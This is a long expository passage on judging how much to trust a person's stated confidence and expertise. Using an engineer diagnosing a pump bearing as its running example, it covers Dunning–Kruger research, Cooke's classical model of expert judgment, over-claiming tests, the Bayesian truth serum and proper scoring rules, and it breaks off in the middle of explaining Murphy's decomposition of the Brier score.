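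Feedback often makes the difference between real knowledge and overconfidence. A financial analyst may be skilled at judging whether a company will do well, and may soon find out if she was wrong. That doesn't mean she can judge whether its shares are underpriced, but her knowledge of the company can make her confident about that too. Kahneman and Klein warn that neither the professional nor an observer can easily tell where the real skill ends.

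An assistant can't settle this by asking the engineer whether she is an expert. It can ask about her work instead:

- **Does the fault give signs that someone could observe?** A failing bearing often makes noise or heat. Whether the pump will last another five years may depend on loads that nobody can foresee.
- **How soon does she find out whether she was right, and how clearly?** If she opens the pumps herself, she knows within the hour. If she sends them to an outside workshop that returns them without a report, twenty years may have taught her little.
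- **Could her own actions make her look right?** Suppose she always replaces the bearing, the seal and the coupling together. The pump will run again whichever part was at fault, and she may credit the bearing, much as the physician credited his intuition.
- **How many cases like this one has she seen?** Two years in a busy repair shop can provide more practice than twenty years at a plant where a bearing fails every other winter.
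- **Is today's question the one she gets feedback on?** She may be excellent at saying which part has failed and no better than the assistant at saying how long a worn part will last.

Good answers show only that she could have acquired the skill. Kahneman and Klein note that people learn at different rates even in favourable conditions, and that not every dedicated chess player becomes a grandmaster. Bad answers are more informative, because if nobody could have learned to make a particular judgment, the assistant should give her long experience of making it very little weight. She may still have seen something relevant today, and these questions don't test for that.

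### How much her confidence adds

Confidence is the signal that an assistant always gets, and it carries some information. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* reports that people are usually more accurate when they rate themselves as more confident, but the relationship is modest and their ratings are too high on average. It describes the same pattern in language models.

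One reason the relationship isn't stronger is that confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together rather than on how good it is. Kahneman and Klein point out that redundant, flimsy evidence makes people overconfident. If three colleagues tell the engineer that the bearing is failing, she may feel sure of it even though all three heard it from the same shift supervisor.

Feedback doesn't always correct overconfidence. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and left each interview sure he knew how the candidate would perform. Statistics from the officer school showed that his assessments were almost worthless. He believed the statistics but still felt just as sure about the next candidate.

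How far to discount a person's confidence also depends on how hard the question is. Moore and Healy's students overrated their scores on hard quizzes and underrated them on easy ones, a common pattern called the hard–easy effect. If most engineers can diagnose a fault correctly, a colleague who says she is 70% sure may be too modest. If most engineers would get it wrong, a claim to be 90% sure should be discounted more than usual. But people can still be overconfident on easy questions, since the same students gave ranges that were too narrow on both easy and hard quizzes.

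A wrong theory can reverse the relationship between confidence and accuracy. Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, describes asking people how much £100 would be worth after 20 years at 5% interest, compounded annually. The answer is £265, but some people assume that the money grows by £5 every year and answer £200, quite confidently. People with no theory are more aware that they don't know. An engineer who believes that high vibration always means a bad bearing would likewise be most confident when a bent shaft had misled her. Her confidence would be consistent and sincere, but it wouldn't help anyone tell the two faults apart.

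### What eyewitnesses show about timing

Confidence is also more informative at some times than at others. Eyewitness identification is the classic case. Suppose a witness picks a man out of a police lineup and says she thinks it was him. The officer thanks her for catching the right person. She sees the man again at a hearing, and by the trial she is certain, though she has learned nothing more about the crime. Some of her familiarity with his face now comes from the lineup and the hearing.

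Her certainty at the trial is therefore a poor guide to whether she was right. Psychologists who study lineups put much more weight on what a witness says at the first identification, provided that the police ran the lineup fairly. The suspect should not stand out, the witness should know that the culprit may not be there, and the officer in charge should not know which person is the suspect. Someone should also record how sure the witness is straight away. Under those conditions, a confident identification is considerably more likely to be correct than a hesitant one, although a sure witness can still be wrong, particularly if the suspect closely resembles the culprit.

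The engineer's confidence can change in the same way. On Monday she says it might be the bearing. By Thursday she has defended the idea in two meetings, a colleague has agreed with her, and she says it is definitely the bearing. If she inspected the pump on Wednesday, Thursday's statement reflects new evidence and the assistant should use it. If she only argued about it, Monday's statement is more reliable. For the same reason, the assistant can learn more from her confidence before she reads its report than from her confidence afterwards.

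Knowing whether the principal is ever unsure also helps. Klein observed that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist giving opinions outside their competence. Kahneman and Klein link this to standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. An engineer who says "ask the electrician" about a motor fault gives the assistant a reason to take her more seriously about bearings. If she has a firm opinion about everything, the assistant can't use her firmness to tell her good claims from her bad ones.

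### Are the least competent people the most confident?

Many people know the Dunning–Kruger effect as the idea that the least skilled people overrate themselves the most. It comes from experiments that Justin Kruger and David Dunning published in 1999. On a test of logical reasoning, the bottom quarter of participants scored at around the 12th percentile but placed themselves, on average, at the 68th (recounted in *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022). Top scorers underrated themselves, but by less. Kruger and Dunning argued that recognising a wrong answer often takes the same knowledge as producing a right one, so people who lack that knowledge make mistakes and can't see them.

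Critics mainly object that the same graph could appear if everyone were equally bad at judging themselves. Suppose nobody has any idea how they did and everyone guesses the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose true average is about the 12th, will overrate themselves by more than 50 points, and the top quarter will underrate themselves by a little over 20. Luck exaggerates the pattern, because some people are in the bottom quarter only because they had a bad day. Their self-estimates don't reflect the bad luck, so they look inflated. This is regression to the mean, and it would happen even if they knew their usual ability perfectly.

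Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, looked for two patterns that these artefacts wouldn't produce. If less able people really judge themselves less accurately, their self-ratings should be more scattered, and the line relating self-rating to ability should bend. Among 929 people who rated their own intelligence and took a reasoning test, there was no significant difference in scatter, and the line was essentially straight.

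Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, argues that their result on scatter probably came from how they converted people's self-ratings into IQ points. Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, repeated the analysis on a British birth cohort, measuring ability with 18 tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16, and did find the effect. Dunning cites a study that sorted economics students by their grades in earlier courses instead of by the exam they were rating themselves on, so that a bad day on the exam could not put a student in the low-ability group. The effect shrank somewhat but remained.

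The Dunning–Kruger effect may be real but small. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, repeated two of the original experiments with about 3,500 people each. A model in which low scorers are worse at telling whether an answer is right fitted the results better than one in which everyone is equally good at it. In the better-fitting model, someone who gets every grammar question wrong misjudges 45% of their answers, and someone with a perfect score misjudges 35%. For logic, the figures are 50% and 35%. Gignac (2024), in *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, also analysed grammar and logic tests from two samples of about 3,500. He attributed at most 7 to 9 percentile points of overestimation to the effect, and only in the 0.2% or so of participants who scored no better than chance.

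The experiment by McIntosh and colleagues is the most useful for an assistant because they asked people about each answer as well as about their overall performance. They gave 151 students and graduates 90 puzzles with two possible answers, and asked after each one how certain they were on a scale from 1 to 4. People who did worse were less confident. Their confidence also separated their right answers from their wrong ones less well, but only because they had less information, which they used as efficiently as the better performers used theirs.

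So the assistant has no good reason to treat confidence as a sign of incompetence. If anything, the more confident of two strangers is somewhat more likely to be the skilled one, at least on puzzles like these.

General claims of competence deserve much less weight. In a class of 95 medical students that Dunning describes, 36 failed an assessment in cardiopulmonary resuscitation, and only three of them realised this before watching a video of themselves. If the other 33 would all have said they had passed, "I passed" had a likelihood ratio of at most 36/33, or about 1.1, even if every student who passed would have said so too. In another study, of more than 1,100 medical students, those who got a D+ or lower had expected a B− on average, while those who got an A had expected a B+. Dunning argues that such errors have consequences whatever causes them. Whether the cause is statistical noise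 or lack of insight, the assistant should not rely on the students' estimates.

The wording of the question can also matter. PsyPost's *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* describes students who rated their general knowledge of politics modestly and fairly accurately. The researchers suspect that asking people how they did on a test they have just taken leads them to assume they did better than average.

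People's sense of their own expertise also affects whether they follow advice. In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2019), 529 people played a repeated game in which three diners split the bill and each chose a cheap or an expensive dish. A software adviser recommended a dish in each round. Players who said beforehand that they were familiar with this kind of game reported more trust in the adviser but followed its advice less. An engineer may therefore reject an assistant's diagnosis of a pump only because pumps feel familiar to her. The assistant should not count her willingness to overrule it as evidence, beyond her disagreement itself, that she knows something it doesn't.

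### When AI supplies the words and the confidence

A well-written technical explanation used to be some evidence of competence, because it was hard to produce without understanding the subject. Suppose that 60% of engineers who understood bearings could write a convincing account of how one fails, and 15% of those who didn't. Such an account would have a likelihood ratio of 4 for understanding. If a chatbot raises the figures to 95% and 85%, the ratio falls to about 1.1. The account may be better, and the assistant can still check whether it is correct, but it is almost no evidence that the sender understands bearings. Details that a chatbot could not have known, such as which side of the housing was hot, are still evidence of the sender's own knowledge.

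The Association for Psychological Science warns that confident answers from a language model may also inflate a non-expert's own confidence. It adds that people rely on a model most when it sounds sure and they are unsure. The added confidence would then tend to be greatest in the areas where people know least.

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) reports an experiment in which 85 participants at European universities worked through an academic concept and a logic puzzle with one of four AI assistants. Those with a standard assistant felt they understood the material well but learned the least. An assistant that gave guided hints produced the largest gains. Participants judged their own understanding most accurately with an assistant that framed its explanations as coming from their future self, but using it also took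 more mental effort.

The comparison is rough because each assistant was used by only about 20 people. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show that AI help raises confidence more than skill. It does suggest that the kind of help matters, and that someone who has just read a complete, fluent answer may misjudge how much of it they understood.

In the pump case, this creates a new way to count evidence twice. If the engineer pasted the sensor logs into another chatbot last night and it identified the bearing as the cause, her 90% confidence this morning may come from that chatbot's analysis of logs the assistant has already seen. She may sound like an independent expert and sincerely believe the diagnosis is her own. Before giving her confidence any weight, the assistant should find out whether she was already sure when she left the pump.

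## Questions and tests that bring out real knowledge

The assistant can check the engineer's claim or test the engineer herself. Checking the claim should come first because it usually takes less effort and is always more relevant to today's pump. Testing the engineer takes longer and is useful mainly when the assistant will work with her again.

### Checking the claim

Sometimes the quickest way to settle a disagreement about a bearing is to inspect it. Even an imperfect check can make the engineer's reliability matter much less. Suppose a handheld vibration meter flags 90% of bad bearings and 5% of sound ones, a likelihood ratio of 18. Before the check, an assistant that ignores her claim puts the probability that the bearing is bad at 20%, and one that takes her to be discerning puts it at 67%. If the meter flags the bearing, their estimates rise to 82% and 97%. If it doesn't, they fall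 to 3% and 17%. The gap between the two estimates therefore shrinks from 47 percentage points to about 15. This assumes that her mistakes and the meter's are unrelated. If a bent shaft can cause both to be wrong, the reading is weaker evidence.

A check can't show whether she knew or only guessed. But if she and the assistant each write down a probability before anyone opens the housing, the result also becomes the first entry in her track record.

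Many claims have no cheap check. Nobody can inspect a forecast, and some inspections mean shutting down the plant.

### Asking what she observed

People can often share their private knowledge. Before showing the engineer its report, the assistant asks what she noticed at the pump that the sensors wouldn't record. She says she heard grinding at about six that morning. "Had you looked at the logs by then?" it asks. She hadn't, and no person or chatbot had mentioned the bearing to her. "If it isn't the bearing," the assistant asks, "what else would you expect it to be, and how could we tell?" Probably the coupling, she says, but then the bearing housing shouldn't be hot. She hasn't felt the housing yet, so she goes to check.

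The assistant can now reason about the noise itself, which she heard before she saw any of the evidence they share. If grinding accompanies 60% of bearing faults and 10% of other faults, its likelihood ratio is 6, and the assistant's probability of a bearing fault rises from 20% to 60%. Those two likelihoods can come from maintenance records, so her overconfidence no longer affects the answer. The assistant still relies on her to have heard the noise correctly and reported it honestly, but a recording on her phone would remove most of that reliance.

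Once the assistant has taken the noise into account, it shouldn't also count her 90% as evidence, unless she can interpret the noise better than the assistant can from the records. For example, she may be able to tell a dry bearing from a loose guard by the pitch.

Asking what would change her mind often suggests a check, as it did here. If she says that nothing would, she might well have made the same claim about a sound bearing, and her statement would then be almost no evidence that this one is bad. But someone holding the broken bearing would also say that nothing could change her mind, so the assistant should ask why before it discounts her claim.

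This procedure fails when the knowledge is a skill that the person can't explain, as with nurses who sense that a patient is getting worse. It can also produce reasons that had nothing to do with the belief, because people asked to justify themselves will usually think of something. A detail that someone can verify is therefore better evidence than a good explanation. An open question such as "What did you notice?" leaves her to supply that detail, whereas "Did you hear grinding?" invites a yes.

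### Asking for a range

Some disagreements concern a quantity, such as how many days the pump will last. If the assistant asks for a range that the engineer is 90% sure of, she will probably make it too narrow. The workshops that Burgman and colleagues ran used a four-step format, which lets people choose a range first and judge it afterwards:

1. What is the lowest number of days it could realistically last?
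2. What is the highest?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How sure are you that the true number lies between your lowest and your highest?

Asking about the extremes first makes the principal consider them before she settles on a best guess. She also doesn't have to work out what a 90% range would look like.

Suppose she gives a range of 6 to 20 days, a best guess of 10 days, and 60% confidence in the range. To compare her with someone who is 90% sure of a range, analysts commonly stretch each side in proportion. Her lower limit becomes 10 − 4 × 90/60, or 4 days, and her upper limit becomes 10 + 10 × 90/60, or 25 days. This is a convenient approximation, and it gets less reliable the further the range has to stretch.

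The width of the range shows how much she is claiming to know. If 90% of pumps with these symptoms last between 3 and 40 days, her range of 4 to 25 days implies that she knows something about this particular pump. If she had said 3 to 40 days, she would have claimed no private knowledge, however firmly she said it.

One range can't show whether the claim is justified. If the pump lasts 12 days, that falls inside her range, but also inside the range anyone could have taken from the records. A cautious person can give wide ranges that are nearly always right, and someone who wants to look competent can give narrow ones. It takes several questions with known answers to tell these people apart.

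### Seed questions and the classical model

Seed questions come from the person's own field, and the tester knows the answers or soon will. The best-studied way of using them is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology. Analysts have used it on nuclear safety, ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. It works as follows:

1. The analyst collects seed questions, usually about ten. For the engineer, one might be how many hours a particular bearing at another plant ran before it failed.
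2. For each question, the expert gives three numbers. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the lowest, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. Her numbers divide the possible answers into four bins with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
3. The analyst counts how many true answers fall into each bin and calculates a p-value, which is the probability of a mismatch at least this large if her probabilities were right. This is her score for statistical accuracy, and a high value is good.
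4. The analyst scores her informativeness, meaning how tightly her numbers concentrate the probability.
5. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get her weight. Anyone whose accuracy is below a cut-off gets no weight.

For the accuracy score, let N be the number of questions, p the probability of a bin and s the share of true answers that fell into it. The analyst calculates

2N × the sum over the four bins of s ln(s/p)

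and looks up the result in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. For informativeness, the analyst sets a plausible range for each question, wide enough to hold the truth and every expert's numbers with a little to spare. If r is the fraction of that range that a bin covers, informativeness is the sum of p ln(p/r), averaged over the questions.

Suppose the engineer and a colleague each answer ten seed questions. Five of the true answers fall outside the engineer's 90% ranges, and one falls outside her colleague's. On a plausible range from 0 to 100, her low, middle and high estimates are typically 30, 40 and 55, and his are 20, 40 and 70.

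| | True answers in each bin | Accuracy | Informativeness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 3, 2, 3, 2 | 0.014 | 0.97 | 0.014 |
| Colleague | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

Her ranges are half as wide as his, and her informativeness is more than twice as high, but he gets about 20 times her weight. Accuracy also affects the weights more than informativeness does in real panels. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that accuracy scores typically vary by a factor of about 10,000 among five experts answering ten questions, while even a factor of two in informativeness is noteworthy.

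The analyst tries different cut-offs, scores each resulting weighted average as if it were one more expert, and keeps the cut-off whose average scores best. Any cut-off above 0.014 would exclude the engineer. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, reviewed 530 experts from 49 studies, and about three-quarters of them, like her, had accuracy scores below 0.05.

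### Do the weights work on new questions?

A good score on seed questions is useful only if it predicts accuracy on the questions that matter, whose answers may not be known for decades. Researchers therefore use some of the seed questions to set each expert's weight and test the weights on the rest. They usually compare the results with an average that gives every expert equal weight.

In the most extensive early test, Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split of the seed questions in 62 studies. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) reports that performance weights beat equal weights in 45 of them, or 73%. The combined score, accuracy times informativeness, was typically about 2.5 times as high with performance weights.

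Other researchers had found less evidence that performance weights help. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, set the weights using the others and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies but not across 40.

Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and he gave the example of a coin. One expert says the chance of heads is 80% and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their average is 50%. Removing one tail makes the remaining tosses favour the first expert by 4 to 1, so the weighted average gives heads 68% and the missing tail only 32%. Removing a head instead gives the missing head only 32%. Each prediction favours the expert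 who did worse on the missing question. Over ten tosses, this makes the weighted average look about 100 times less likely than the equal average, although the two should be identical.

The bias is real, but it doesn't show that performance weights work. Better evidence comes from tests that hold back several questions at once. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights did better in 26 of 33 newer studies, and Cooke and colleagues later extended the count to 42 of 49. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about twice in ten million tries.

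These results call for some caution because Cooke is an author of much of the later work, and the main comparison uses the score that the weights are designed to maximise. But performance weights also did well on a simpler measure. In 74% of the predictions that Eggstaff and colleagues tested, the middle estimate from performance weighting was closer to the truth than the one from equal weighting.

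Most of the gain from performance weighting comes from narrower ranges. On questions held back from the weighting, its average accuracy score in the 49 studies was 0.43, slightly worse than the 0.54 for equal weights, but it made up for this by being considerably more informative.

Asking experts for ranges may matter more than weighting the experts by performance. When Cooke and colleagues averaged only the experts' middle estimates, the errors were typically 1.65 times as large as with performance weights and 1.46 times as large as with equal weights on the experts' full distributions. An assistant that consults three engineers would get most of the benefit by asking each for a range and combining the ranges instead of averaging the middle estimates.

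Performance weights can also fail. In one study of fistula, all eight experts scored poorly. When Cooke set the weights with only one or two seed questions, performance weights beat equal weights in just 21 of 55 attempts, probably because an expert who got lucky on those questions received most of the weight. The method works best when the panel includes at least one really good expert.

Cooke and colleagues tested whether differences between experts are more than luck by shuffling the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each artificial expert had a random mixture of real people's answers. If the differences were only luck, the real panel's average accuracy should have exceeded that of 95% of the shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that the differences might be pure chance in about one panel in five.

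### What a seed score can miss

The classical model is a good guide to whether the assistant can take someone's numbers at face value, but a poor guide to whether she knows anything. Cooke gives an example of two forecasters who each give a probability of rain, from 5% to 95%, for each of 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. The second is terribly calibrated, because it never rains when her forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. Yet she gets the better score under the standard rule for grading probability forecasts.

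Cooke takes this as a reason not to rate experts by adding up such scores. But an assistant that noticed the pattern would learn far more from the second forecaster. Likewise, if the engineer's ranges are too narrow but well centred, the assistant should widen them and keep consulting her, even though the classical model would give her almost no weight.

The choice of questions also has a large effect on scores. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) analyzed a study of ice sheets in which 20 experts answered 16 questions. Differences between questions accounted for 55% of the variation in where the truth fell within each expert's distribution, and differences between experts accounted for less than 2%. This matters less in a panel, because everyone answers the same questions. An assistant with one user has nobody to compare her with,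 so a bad score may only mean that it chose hard questions. It should at least answer them itself, without looking at the answers, so that it has a score to compare with hers.

Similar seed questions can make all the experts score badly at once. If all ten questions concern bearings that failed in the same heatwave, a well-calibrated engineer who didn't know about the heat could miss most of them for that reason alone. Calleo (2026) simulated this problem in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. In the worst case, a test meant to reject 5% of perfectly calibrated experts rejected 68%. In three real studies whose questions shared regions, periods or subjects, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

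A small set of questions can also mislead. Cooke calculated that, with five questions, someone whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time has a 24% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated person.

Cooke and colleagues note that finding good seed questions requires detailed knowledge of the subject, and that experts often spend longer agreeing on a set than the analyst spends producing it. An assistant with access to a plant's repair history could draft dozens quickly, though someone would still have to judge whether they resemble the current problem. Language models are easier to test than people because asking them more questions takes little effort. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used Cooke's weights to combine several models' answers to exam questions. Accuracy rose from 85.85% with five seed questions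 per subject to 87.42% with fifty.

### Invented terms

A quicker test is to ask someone which technical terms they know from a list that includes a few made-up ones. The psychologist Delroy Paulhus and colleagues introduced this over-claiming technique in 2003. It separates what people know from their readiness to say they know it.

Suppose the list has 20 real terms from pump maintenance and 10 invented ones. The engineer says she knows 18 of the real terms and 6 of the invented ones. Her colleague claims 12 and 1. If the assistant counted only the real terms, she would look better informed. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise, gives a fairer comparison:

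knowledge: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

caution: c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of real terms a person claims to know, and the false-alarm rate is the share of invented terms they claim to know. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28.

The engineer's rates are 90% and 60%, so her d′ is 1.28 − 0.25, or 1.03, and her c is −0.77. The colleague's rates are 60% and 10%, so his d′ is 1.53 and his c is 0.51. He is better at telling real terms from false ones, and she says yes much more readily. Her "I know that one" has a likelihood ratio of 90/60, or 1.5, and his has a ratio of 60/10, or 6.

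These figures are rough because the test used only ten invented terms. If the colleague had claimed to know two more of them, the likelihood ratio of his statements would have fallen from 6 to 2. An invented term may also sound so much like a real one that a sensible person works out what it would mean and claims to know it. And anyone with a search engine can find out which terms are real.

Even a good result shows only that she knows the vocabulary, which some excellent mechanics don't. A related test, which asks people questions they can't be expected to answer, has had disappointing results. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) tried 20 measures of reasoning and knowledge, and the score on these questions was among the least informative about general proficiency.

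Slipping false terms into a conversation also creates a problem of trust, because the assistant is misleading the person it works for. It can avoid this by saying beforehand that some terms are invented. The warning may make people more cautious, but it doesn't reveal which terms are false.

### Asking what other people will say

People who know something unusual often know that it is unusual. Drazen Prelec used this idea in the Bayesian truth serum (2004), a scoring method for questions whose answers nobody can check. Everyone gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. In 2017 Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published a simpler version, which picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

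When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most people to get it wrong. More people therefore say no than the group predicted, even if most say yes.

The same could happen at the plant. Suppose 20 technicians say whether the bearing or the seal is at fault. Twelve say the bearing and predict that 80% of the group will agree. Eight say the seal, because they have heard about a bad batch, and predict that 70% will say the bearing. The average prediction is 76% for the bearing and 24% for the seal, but the actual votes are 60% and 40%. The seal is surprisingly popular because it got more votes than the group predicted.

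The truth serum turns this into a score for each person. One part rewards accurate predictions of the vote. The other depends on the person's own answer:

information score = ln(actual share giving that answer / typical predicted share)

The typical share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Here the score is 0.53 for the eight who chose the seal and −0.23 for the twelve who chose the bearing. Prelec showed that in a large group with a common prior, each person does best by answering honestly if the others do.

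The method compares a prediction with an actual vote, so it can't be used if the engineer is the only person the assistant can ask. It can also be misleading with a group. If the bad batch of seals were a false rumour that the others hadn't heard, the eight technicians who believed it would give the same answers and get the same high scores as if it were true.

An assistant with one user could still ask her to predict how other engineers had answered, if it already knew their answers. *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters* (2024) tested something similar. People made a forecast, predicted what an average forecaster and an exceptionally good one would say, and could then revise their own. In the pump case, the engineer's prediction may be most useful for the follow-up question it allows. If she expects most of her colleagues to blame something else, the assistant can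 ask what she knows that they don't.

### Scoring people against the crowd

A group also lets you score forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. The average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than most individual forecasts, so it can substitute for the unknown outcome. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho give an example in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*. A student puts the chance of finishing a dissertation before the end of 2022 at 15%, while a crowd of experts puts it at 25%. Under a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (perfect) to 2, the student's forecast would score 1.445 if the dissertation were finished by then and 0.045 if it weren't. Weighting these scores by the crowd's probabilities gives an expected score of 0.395.

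They tested the method on 175 people who made forecasts about economics, politics and COVID-19 in five rounds. People's average expected scores correlated at 0.66 with their actual scores. Expected scores on one set of questions also predicted accuracy on another set almost as well as actual scores did. Most of the benefit came from filtering out people who made large errors.

Crowd scores may work for AI forecasters too. Hege and Kutyniok (2026) found that these scores predicted language models' later performance almost as well as Brier scores did. The result depended heavily on how they calculated the crowd's forecast. Simple averages could do badly, while averaging on the log-odds scale and then moving the average further from 50% worked consistently well.

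This method is seriously flawed for finding private knowledge because repeating the crowd's forecast earns the best possible expected score. The student would have scored 0.375 by saying 25%. If 20 engineers who haven't been near the pump put the chance of a bad bearing at 20%, and the one who heard it grinding says 90%, her expected score is a very poor 1.30. She would rank as the worst forecaster in the group even though she is the only one with private knowledge. An assistant could use crowd scores to judge her general ability on questions where everyone has the same evidence, but it shouldn't use them on a question where she may know more than the rest.

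### General tests of forecasting skill

Some tests don't concern the person's field at all. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) sorts more than 40 measures of forecasting skill into five groups. Ranked roughly from best to worst at predicting accuracy, they are past accuracy, agreement with the crowd, behaviour such as how often people update their forecasts, psychological tests, and expertise, which includes credentials and self-rated knowledge. Past accuracy takes a long time to measure. To find "superforecasters", roughly the top 2% in a large tournament, researchers scored thousands of volunteers on more than 100 questions over about nine months.

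*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour alternative that explains 75% of the variance in how accurately people forecast many kinds of events. The test combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. Sensitivity to base rates and skill at Bayesian reasoning predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as well as superforecasters. But only two-thirds of known superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so selecting only the top quarter would have rejected the other third.

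The reasoning tasks predict later accuracy fairly well without any forecasts. Merkle and colleagues gave a set of them to 1,194 people, and the scores correlated at about 0.67 with later accuracy (45% of the variance). In their smaller first study, with 170 people, the full set took about 103 minutes and correlated at 0.70, while a 17-minute selection correlated at 0.61. One of the best tasks takes only two or three minutes. It tests whether people choose worse odds because they contain a larger number, for instance by preferring 9 chances in 100 to 1 in 10.

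They also designed an adaptive version, in which a computer chooses each task based on the person's earlier scores. It gave people the tasks in much the same order, so a short fixed list would work almost as well.

These tests are better at identifying weak forecasters than at distinguishing good ones from very good ones. They would probably also predict accuracy less well among engineers than among the general public, because engineers differ less in how well they handle numbers. And they can't show who has observed something relevant, since a poor forecaster may have clearly heard the pump's noise when a brilliant one has never been near it. An assistant could reasonably use a general test to choose whom to consult about many future questions, but not to decide who is right about the bearing.

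### Users who look up the answers or resent the test

A user can look up the answers to any test with fixed answers. With a chatbot this takes seconds, and she may not think of it as cheating, since she normally works by looking things up. If the assistant wants to know how well she finds answers, it should let her. If it wants to know what she already knows about the pump, it needs questions that a search can't answer. Cooke and colleagues suggest asking about measurements that someone has made but not published. Asking her to predict tomorrow's sensor readings would also work. Looking things up is less of a problem when the assistant asks what she observed, because she can't search for what the pump sounded like at six this morning.

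It is harder to design a test that people won't resent. An engineer with twenty years' experience may not want to be quizzed by software that is supposed to help her. She may refuse, or rush through the questions and get a score that reflects her irritation. She may also stop volunteering what she notices, and the assistant would then lose more than it could learn from the test. Testing her secretly would only delay her resentment until she found out.

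Telling her the purpose of the questions should help, as should having the assistant answer them too and showing her both sets of results. Questions that she has a reason to answer anyway would be better still. Before each repair, the assistant can ask what she expects to find and how sure she is, and record its own answer beside hers. This takes a few seconds, and she finds out whether she was right when she opens the pump.

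## Scoring a record of stated beliefs

If the engineer states a probability before each repair, the assistant can record it alongside whether the fault turned up. A single entry can't show that her 70% was wrong, since a fault that is 70% likely may or may not turn up. The whole list can show that her probabilities were off, and there are standard scores for grading it. But the assistant has to choose a score carefully, because a person who knows nothing about pumps can get a perfect result on some of them.

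### Two scores that reward honesty

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed in 1950, is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. If the engineer says 90% and the bearing is at fault, she scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01. If the bearing is sound, she scores 0.81. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for both possible answers, which doubles every score.)

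The logarithmic score is −ln(r), where r is the probability she gave to what happened. Her 90% scores 0.11 if she is right and 2.30 if she is wrong. The logarithmic score differs most from the Brier score near certainty. Going from 99% to 99.9% on a false claim raises the Brier score only from 0.980 to 0.998, but the logarithmic score from 4.6 to 6.9. A false claim at 100% scores infinity, and her average then stays infinite however well she does later. People often say "100%" loosely, so the Brier score is usually safer for a person's record.

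Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that she gets the best score she can expect by stating what she believes. Suppose she believes the probability is p but says q. Her expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on what she says, and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p. Her expected logarithmic score is −p ln(q) − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the minimum is again at q = p.

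Some sensible-looking scores don't have this property. If the assistant used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better, an engineer who believed 70% would expect to score 0.42 by saying so and 0.30 by saying 100%. Even a proper score can stop rewarding honesty if the plant gives a prize only to the engineer with the best score, because an extreme forecast may offer a better chance of winning. And if she cares more about getting a new pump than about her score, no scoring rule will give her enough reason to be honest.

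### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

To calculate them, the assistant groups the forecasts by the number stated, so that all the 90% claims go together.

- **Calibration error** is the squared difference between a group's stated probability and the share of its claims that came true, averaged over all the forecasts.
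- **Resolution** is the squared difference between that share and the overall base rate, averaged in the same way.
- **Base-rate uncertainty** is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate. It depends only on the questions, and it equals the Brier score of someone who states the base rate every time.

The two rain forecasters in Cooke's earlier example show how much the parts can differ. One, here called Anna, is perfectly calibrated. The other, here called Ben, gives forecasts that fall on the correct side of 50% every day. Both use each of the probabilities 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95% on 100 days, and both see rain on 500 of the 1,000 days, so the base rate is 50%.

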